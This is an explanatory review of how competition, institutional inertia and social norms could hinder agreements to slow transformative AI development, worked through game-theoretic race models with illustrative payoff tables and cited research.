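# Would competition, institutional inertia or social norms slow a coordinated transition to transformative AI?

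## What a coordinated transition is, and what slowing it could mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a coordinated transition, the leading AI companies and states would agree how fast to develop it and under what conditions. People who doubt that this will happen, or that it will happen in time, point out that companies and states compete, organisations keep to their habits, laws and treaties take years, and social norms can favour speed as well as caution. Some also expect firms and public bodies to take up AI slowly whatever anyone agrees, which would delay the use of AI rather than the agreement.

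### What counts as transformative

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the usual definition of transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a good deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways while still lacking many human abilities. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might perform, at about the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or for more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the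 main driver of such a transition.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps partly because "transformative" also describes smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), separate three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Karnofsky's definition belongs at that level. AI that changed offices as much as electric motors changed factories would not meet that definition. The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek make a similar comparison when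 they write of what may be the largest economic change since the industrial revolution.

Most writing about agreements has a narrower target. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Others write about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail because AI's military and civilian uses look alike and both will be everywhere, whereas a project to build superintelligence would stand out. An agreement limited to superintelligence would restrain a few very large projects and leave hospitals and insurers free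 to adopt existing AI.

### Four forms of agreement

The companies could agree on a pace among themselves, as the heads of several of them urged in 2026. Each would increase its models' capabilities only as fast as safety work and institutions can keep up.

States could agree on limits and impose them on the companies in their territory. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

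Governments could also pool their efforts in one international project, which would remove the rival that each side fears. Katzke and Futerman mention this among proposals for cooperation, along with a global moratorium.

The last form is a moratorium, a complete halt followed by an agreed restart. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts from this statement and studies when a halt would serve a state's own interest. Such a halt requires one agreement to stop and a later one that the conditions for restarting have been met.

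The forms can overlap. A pact between companies could make a treaty easier to reach, and a treaty could set up a joint project. They differ mostly in whose agreement they require. A handful of companies can make a pact without waiting for any parliament, but it binds only those that join. Once governments have negotiated, ratified and enforced a treaty, it also binds companies that didn't want it.

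### Three things a force could slow

Slowing a coordinated transition could mean delaying agreement, weakening an agreement once the parties have made it, or slowing the development and use of AI itself. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Rivalry, for example, might delay an agreement or lead the parties to cheat on it, but it very probably would not make AI arrive later or spread more slowly. Similarly, fear of antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may arrange together, could for years keep companies from agreeing on a common pace, but it would not affect how fast each of them trains its next model.

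Competition gives AI companies a reason to want an agreement but also makes one harder to reach. In a model that UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, described in 2026, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the market, so AI arrives sooner. Agreement becomes harder because any company that slows down alone loses ground. Bueno de Mesquita, of the same school, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may still favour common rules because those rules also bind their rivals. Even after companies sign an agreement, competition gives them a reason to break it.

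Inertia is the tendency of an organisation, institution or practice to continue as it is after conditions have changed. One example is the QWERTY keyboard, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* includes as a case of lock-in. An inventor patented the layout for typewriters in 1878, and people still use it although many now think it is poor. Inertia can delay both international agreement on AI and the adoption of AI itself. A foreign ministry that handles AI through procedures it built for slower matters will be late to join negotiations, and a hospital that keeps its paper forms will be slow to start using AI. Once an agreement is in place, though, inertia may help to preserve it, because inspectorates and reporting routines also outlast the circumstances that produced them.

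A coordinated transition depends on reaching agreement before transformative AI arrives. An agreement that takes five years to negotiate will be early if transformative AI is ten years away, but useless if it is three years away. A force that speeds up AI can therefore defeat coordination without slowing negotiations, and one that delays agreement and AI equally may leave the chances of coordination about the same.

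### Collective action

Even if every party would like a slower transition, they may not bring one about. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), against many earlier writers, that a common interest is not enough to make people act together. He reasoned that when a group produces a public good, one from which nobody can be excluded, each member benefits whether or not he contributes, and so has a reason to leave the work to the rest. In AI, this free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. If four companies spend a year on testing while a fifth does not, the fifth gains from the public trust and published safety methods that the others produced, and it may also take their customers.

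Olson argued that free riding gets worse as a group grows, and that large groups usually need selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on what each member does. By his reasoning, coordination on AI should be easier at first, because few companies train the most capable models and few states could host them, and should get harder with each newcomer.

In a collective action problem such as this, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) uses "collective action" more broadly, for the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result, and finds that writers on AI had mostly neglected what social scientists already knew about it. Its main distinction, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute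 summarises it, is between cases where individual and collective interests converge and cases where they diverge. Companies choosing a common technical platform have converging interests, since each gains by using what the others use. In an adversarial race, the interests diverge. According to the paper, not every race is dangerous, and some might bring useful AI sooner; the danger comes when a developer's interest in speed diverges from the general interest in safety.

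Problems also differ in the kind of good at stake. A good is excludable if its provider can limit who uses it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. De Neufville (2021) explains that private and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous, as with software that any number of paying customers can run. Protection from an AI disaster is not rivalrous either, but nobody can exclude a reckless developer from it or charge them for it.

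De Neufville and Baum also ask whether success depends on a single actor or on several together. One laboratory can find a safety method and publish it for everyone, but a halt holds only if every capable developer takes part, including the least willing.

The review groups the remedies into three types: government regulation, private markets, and self-organisation by the community concerned. De Neufville and Baum expect none to cover every problem and prefer a mix at different scales. Regulation is the obvious way to stop free riders within one country. No government has authority over states, so a treaty between them is a form of self-organisation, and each country then regulates within its own borders.

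### Two games

The problem can be modeled as a game between two parties, A and B, which may be companies or states. Each chooses to go slowly or fast without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how much each party values each outcome, with A's payoff first.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
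| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Both going fast is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the only equilibrium here. If both were going slowly, either could move from 3 to 4 by speeding up.

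The second game is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A goes fast** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Now A does better to match whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 2.5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 1.5 by going fast. There are two equilibria, one with both slow and one with both fast, and both parties prefer the slow one. Each may still go fast because it doubts that the other will go slowly. If A thinks B will go slowly with probability *q*, going slowly is worth 1 + 2*q* to A and going fast is worth 1.5 + *q*, so A should go slowly only if *q* is greater than one half.

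The confidence a state needs in the other's restraint falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. Katzke and Futerman base much of their case for a treaty on superintelligence on this point. In their example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts their description of the game.) With those payoffs, a state does better to show restraint if it puts the chance of the other's restraint above one in nine.

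A large enough shared risk of disaster turns the first game into the second. Suppose that if one or both parties go fast, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of 1, the same as a party left behind in the race. Going fast alone is then worth 4 − 3*p* on average, and going fast together is worth 2 − *p* to each party. When *p* is one half, these are 2.5 and 1.5, the payoffs in the second table. The game changes once *p* exceeds one third, because going fast alone is then worth less than the 3 each party gets from mutual restraint.

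Abraham and colleagues derive the condition in general terms. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x*, which is below one half, be the chance that a cautious country beats a hurried one, and let *c* be the loss that both countries suffer if either hurries. Hurrying while the other is cautious raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and in a game with two equilibria if *c* is larger. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, the gain is 2, so the game has two equilibria when *c* is above 2.

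A country in this model still hurries if it expects its rival to, however large *c* becomes, because the rival's hurrying already imposes *c* on both of them. This follows from an assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that one hurrying country creates as much danger as two. If the second country's hurrying added to the danger, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival hurried.

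Both countries also have to see the danger. Suppose that in the first game A puts *p* at one half and B puts it at one tenth. B then values going fast alone at 3.7, so it goes fast whatever A does, and A, expecting this, goes fast too despite its fear of disaster. Which game states are in therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe, and the literature is divided on the answer. Katzke and Futerman argue that any state with good reason to race for superintelligence also has good reason to fear the race, which would make it an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, saying that it depends on how the two governments weigh risk against reward.

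Which kind of slowing to worry about depends on whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement is hard to keep because each side gains 1 by breaking it. Inspection alone is not enough, so the parties also need a penalty larger than that gain. In an assurance game, each side wants to keep its promise as long as the other does. The hard part is reaching an agreement, and verification, or checking on one another, may be all they need.

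In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, list five conditions that help companies cooperate. Four concern payoffs: a large shared gain from restraint, a large shared loss from a race, a small loss for a company that holds back alone, and a small gain for one that breaks away. The fifth is trust, which is the probability *q* in the assurance game. They caution that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first, whereas in many industries the firms that came later did better.

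Social norms can alter the payoffs too. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. For example, no law requires people to queue at a bus stop, but most would rather wait than face the disapproval of those they pushed past. Unlike inertia, a norm depends on other people, so someone alone on an island might keep typing on a QWERTY keyboard but would have no reason to queue. If AI developers felt the same disapproval for going fast while others held back, and it lowered their payoff by more than 1, going fast alone in the first table would be worth less than 3 and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. A norm that honoured whoever got there first would instead raise the payoff for going fast alone above 4.

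## Why rivals hurry even when all would prefer to go slowly

In the two games above, each rival can only choose to go slowly or quickly. Estimating how dangerous a race would be also requires assumptions about how much safety each rival gives up, how much speed it gains by doing so, and how often the result is a disaster. In the models below, each rival decides only once how much safety to give up and cannot respond to what the others do.

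### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later ones extend. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

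A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum skill, *µ*, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is enough to close any gap in skill when *µ* is 1 but few gaps when *µ* is 10.

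Suppose two teams have *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. One in ten of its wins now ends in disaster, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety. Both settle at a safety level of 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Each then expects 0.25, half its payoff under complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

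The same reasoning gives the general result. If a team cuts safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The precautions a team takes depend on what it knows about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, because it is more likely to win anyway. If all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level only on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and the leader chooses the highest level at which the runner-up wouldn't benefit from doing this.

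| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formulas for disaster change when *µ* is large. With no information, the risk is zero once *µ* reaches *en*. When teams know their own capability, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) once *µ* passes *en* − *e* + 1. When all capabilities are public, the formula gains an extra term, (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), once *µ* passes *e*. The formulas give these risks:

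| Case | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = ½, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity always raises the risk, and a greater role for skill always lowers it. Extra teams also raise it, except that they lower it when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With enmity (*e*) at ½ and the importance of skill (*µ*) at 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

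Nothing in this model delays AI. Competition leads teams to drop precautions, which also removes any delay those precautions would have caused. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce *n* or *e*. They add that an agreement could move the teams away from the equilibrium altogether.

### What rivals know about each other

In every row of the second table, ignorance is safest. Whether openness between rivals is better than secrecy depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it also depends on how likely the highest score is to win. In their model, two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*mk*)), where *e* is about 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness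 of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 88 percent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*), the extent to which a small lead decides the race, because a state gives up safety only if the extra speed is likely to make it win. When states know each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, while close rivals cut their precautions drastically. These close rivals cause most of the danger when capabilities are public, but they restore their precautions quickly as *m* falls. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from weak states that don't know their rival is also weak, and they respond to a fall in *m* much more slowly. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private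 knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that the main danger is a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, however, transparency helps only while small leads don't settle the outcome, a condition they expect to hold early in research. Verification inspectors could likewise make two rivals hurry by reporting how close they are before any limit binds them.

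The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for intercontinental missiles, in which Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. But they also report that the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind cannot explain that later buildup. They also note that the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Once a project is under way, it can keep hurrying for reasons other than competition with a rival.

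### When losing control costs more than losing the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. A May 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues drops that assumption. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can exceed 1.

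The frontrunner leads by a capability gap Δ. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), where *σ* is technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses shifts the gap by 0.15 in its own favour. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so *σ* measures how far luck decides which one does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

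Suppose the states are equal (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. Its expected payoffs are:

| Cost of catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| *C* = 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| *C* = 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

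When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and each expects 0.28, although each would have had 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption, and here it is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, each state does best by copying its rival, so the two face an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust.

The appendix to the preprint gives the exact thresholds for *C*. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when *C* is at least *LW*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1. If its rival races, the state still prefers to pause when *C* is at least *LsW*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1. For the equal states above, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. When *C* is above 8.9, both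 states pause regardless of what they expect the other to do, an outcome called Safe Harmony. If luck plays a larger part, with *σ* at 0.2, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 2.2.

In the fourth outcome, Subversion, only the laggard races. Let Δ be 0.2 and *C* be 2, with *W* and *σ* as before. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. If it races alone, its chance of winning rises to 38 percent and its expected payoff to 0.21, even after allowing for catastrophe. The frontrunner then expects 0.51 if it keeps pausing and 0.45 if it races too, so it pauses. Verification would not help, because the frontrunner already knows what the laggard will do. A payment might help, because the laggard gains only 0.09 by racing while the frontrunner loses 0.37, so the frontrunner could pay the laggard enough to pause and still be better off.

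A laggard that is hopelessly behind also races in this model, provided *C* isn't too high, because the only downside of racing is the risk that comes with winning. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Roussel and colleagues believe that states are moving towards the outcomes in which pausing is worthwhile. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of government AI safety institutes as signs that people increasingly think losing control would be very harmful. These show that the worry has spread, but not that any leader puts *C* above 1.6. The model may also overstate the benefits of pausing. In the model, two states that pause still get superintelligence,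 one of them still wins, and the risk of catastrophe is zero. A real pause would achieve this only if researchers used it to solve the safety problem completely.

### Would the winner dominate?

In these models, how strongly rivals hurry depends on how much better it is to win than to lose (*e* in one model and *W* in another). Those who favour racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning a race would be enough to secure such an advantage.

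They point out that a developer may need to be many steps ahead, because a lead of one step may give it little power over a rival just behind. Military strength also depends on making weapons in large numbers, and robotics has advanced slowly. A long lead is hard to keep, since followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. They rate AI companies' security at two to three on a five-level scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A rival facing defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

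The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, would quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress makes it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI, so nobody gains the advantage. This is a good reason to fear the race, but it would not deter a government that is confident of keeping control. They accept that none of their arguments is conclusive, and they only modestly lower their estimate of how much the winner would gain.

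Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an illustration in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is true only in a strict sense, because a state still gains 1 by racing if its rival races and loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Any doubt about the rival therefore favours racing. Racing alone would have to be worth less than 3 for a state that trusts its rival to hold back to do better by holding back too. However, they say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they rely more on the argument that a rival's choice isn't fixed, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race as well.

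In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives another reason to doubt that the winner would dominate. He argues that AGI would not provide a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, because AI might help a state find hidden missiles and submarines.

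A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. For equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the prize, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost, *C*, at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. If *W* is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even when *C* is zero. But leaders act on the prize they expect. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is imaginary.

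### Uncertain risks, more players and smaller steps

The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is also uncertain. They chose that figure partly because, in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or lasting loss of control. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, so they don't isolate the extra danger from racing. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, equal states would need a *C* of 2.9 to keep a mutual pause stable, instead of the 1.6 needed at 15 percent.

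*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be to turn the race into an assurance game. A 10 percent chance is enough if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the chance has to be 50 percent if it is only equally bad. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

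The results so far assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states take fewer precautions. Each free rides on the other because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong post, its author reaches the opposite result for the choice of whether to build at all, since a second project would then add to the danger. Shared danger can therefore discourage a state from entering a race while making those already in it more careless.

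Treating each state as a single player hides other reasons why two governments that both want a pause could fail to deliver one. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices. Where governments don't, the number of players is closer to the number of developers, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the base-case risk from 67 to 83 percent when capabilities are public. Roussel and colleagues mention the American election cycle, which can lead a governing party to prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest.

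The paper's case for a moratorium weakens most if states can choose something between pausing and racing. The paper excludes such choices on the ground that governments make coarse decisions. In the earlier example of equal states with *C* at 3, a mutual pause was stable. But a state that secretly accepted a 2 percent risk would win 55 percent of the time and have an expected payoff slightly above 0.50. Its rival could do the same. If each state can choose any level of safety, the paper's formulas give only one equilibrium in which both choose the same level. In that equilibrium, each runs a 20 percent risk and has an expected payoff of −0.20. Complete safety becomes stable again only when *C* reaches 4. Close rivals who agree to pause would therefore have to watch for small breaches as well as for an open race.

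## When rivals slow down without an agreement

The models in the previous section let each rival choose its precautions only once. Companies in a real race can see some of what their competitors do and change speed in response. If a company speeds up and the others follow, it has taken on more danger without gaining a lead. Fear of that response could make companies hold back, which would slow AI development even without an agreement.

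Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking AI companies would do this.

### A model of racing and pacing

In the model, each company chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. While the more capable company, the leader, is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. At or below the threshold, there is no danger. The hazard, *λ*, is the chance of disaster per unit of time. It may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold, but it does not depend on the follower's position.

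Until a disaster occurs, a company with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns profits at the rate exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂). Here *α* measures how strongly the company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both companies earn more when they advance together. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*. Development costs nothing in the model, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

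A company that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed, while one that follows the pacing strategy sets its speed by its position relative to its rival and the threshold. If the two companies are tied, they race up to the threshold and then move at speed *g*, so that capability and safety rise together. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they keep racing. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

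### When pacing holds

Suppose, for simplicity, that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, and that both companies start on the threshold, each earning profits of 1 a year. If both pace, each company's profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) with no danger, and the profit stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If both race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the hazard effectively adds *λ* to the discount rate, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*).

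With the invented values *r* = 0.15, *α* = 0.20, *β* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 to each company. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard is 0.02 a year, 10 if it is 0.05 and 7.7 if it is 0.08.

At a hazard of 0.08, both companies would therefore prefer to pace together. That alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. Suppose each had to fix its speed forever at the start, without seeing the other's choice. The same profit function gives these values, with A's first:

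| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 4.3, 12.5 |
| **A races** | 12.5, 4.3 | 7.7, 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B will keep pacing whatever A does, A gets 12.5 by racing, because its growing lead over B more than makes up for the danger. But if B can see A speed up and immediately race too, A never gets the lead. It then gets 7.7, less than the 10 it gets when both pace, so it keeps pacing.

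Racing can also sustain itself at this hazard. A company with a small lead keeps racing if its rival will race whatever happens. Slowing from full speed to *g* would spare the leader a hazard of 0.08 for as long as it stayed ahead, but would reduce its annual profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.10. If both companies slow down, each regains (1 − *g*)*β*, or 0.05, because its rival is also growing more slowly, so each has a net loss of only 0.05 in annual profit growth.

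These two values are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.05 and (1 − *g*)*α*, here 0.10, both are equilibria. Above 0.10, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a company with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

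The middle range resembles an assurance game, so talks or public promises might move the companies from racing to pacing even if no one can enforce an agreement. Below the lower cutoff, promises and threats cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either company can race and get at least the value of a mutual race, whatever its rival does.

The result above covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let companies remember past conduct. For hazards up to the upper cutoff, companies can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from it, whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff. But memory also allows forms of cooperation that are riskier for everyone else. If a company's own progress raises its profits fast enough, the two companies can take turns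 moving above the threshold and both earn more than by pacing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that companies give up by moving at the speed of safety, and the second effect is larger. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.04, so a hazard of 0.08 rules out the racing equilibrium. If *g* falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.08 and 0.16. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger of a race then comes late. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

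The model may understate restraint, because in a disaster the companies lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to others would pace more readily. But the model also makes restraint easier by assuming that both companies know the hazard and where the threshold lies. Nobody can measure either for AI today, so one company may see too little danger to pace.

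### Leads and late starts

So far we have assumed that the companies start equally advanced and at the threshold. A company that starts ahead has more to lose, because the pacing strategy requires it to let its rival catch up completely. Companies that have already raced past the threshold must forgo growth while they wait for safety to improve, and the systems they have built remain dangerous in the meantime.

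With the same figures as before and a year as the unit of time, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following limits. The lead applies to a leader on the threshold and is measured in years of full-speed development. The wait is the longest that tied companies above the threshold would pause to let safety catch up.

| Annual hazard | Value of mutual racing | Equilibria | Largest lead the leader would give up | Longest wait for safety |
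|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | Racing | None | None |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | Pacing | Any | 3.9 years |

In this model, a leader is more willing to wait when its rival is close behind, whereas close rivals cut their precautions most in the one-shot models of the previous section. The results differ because a leader here can change speed later, so it gives up little by letting a close rival catch up, provided the two then move at the same pace.

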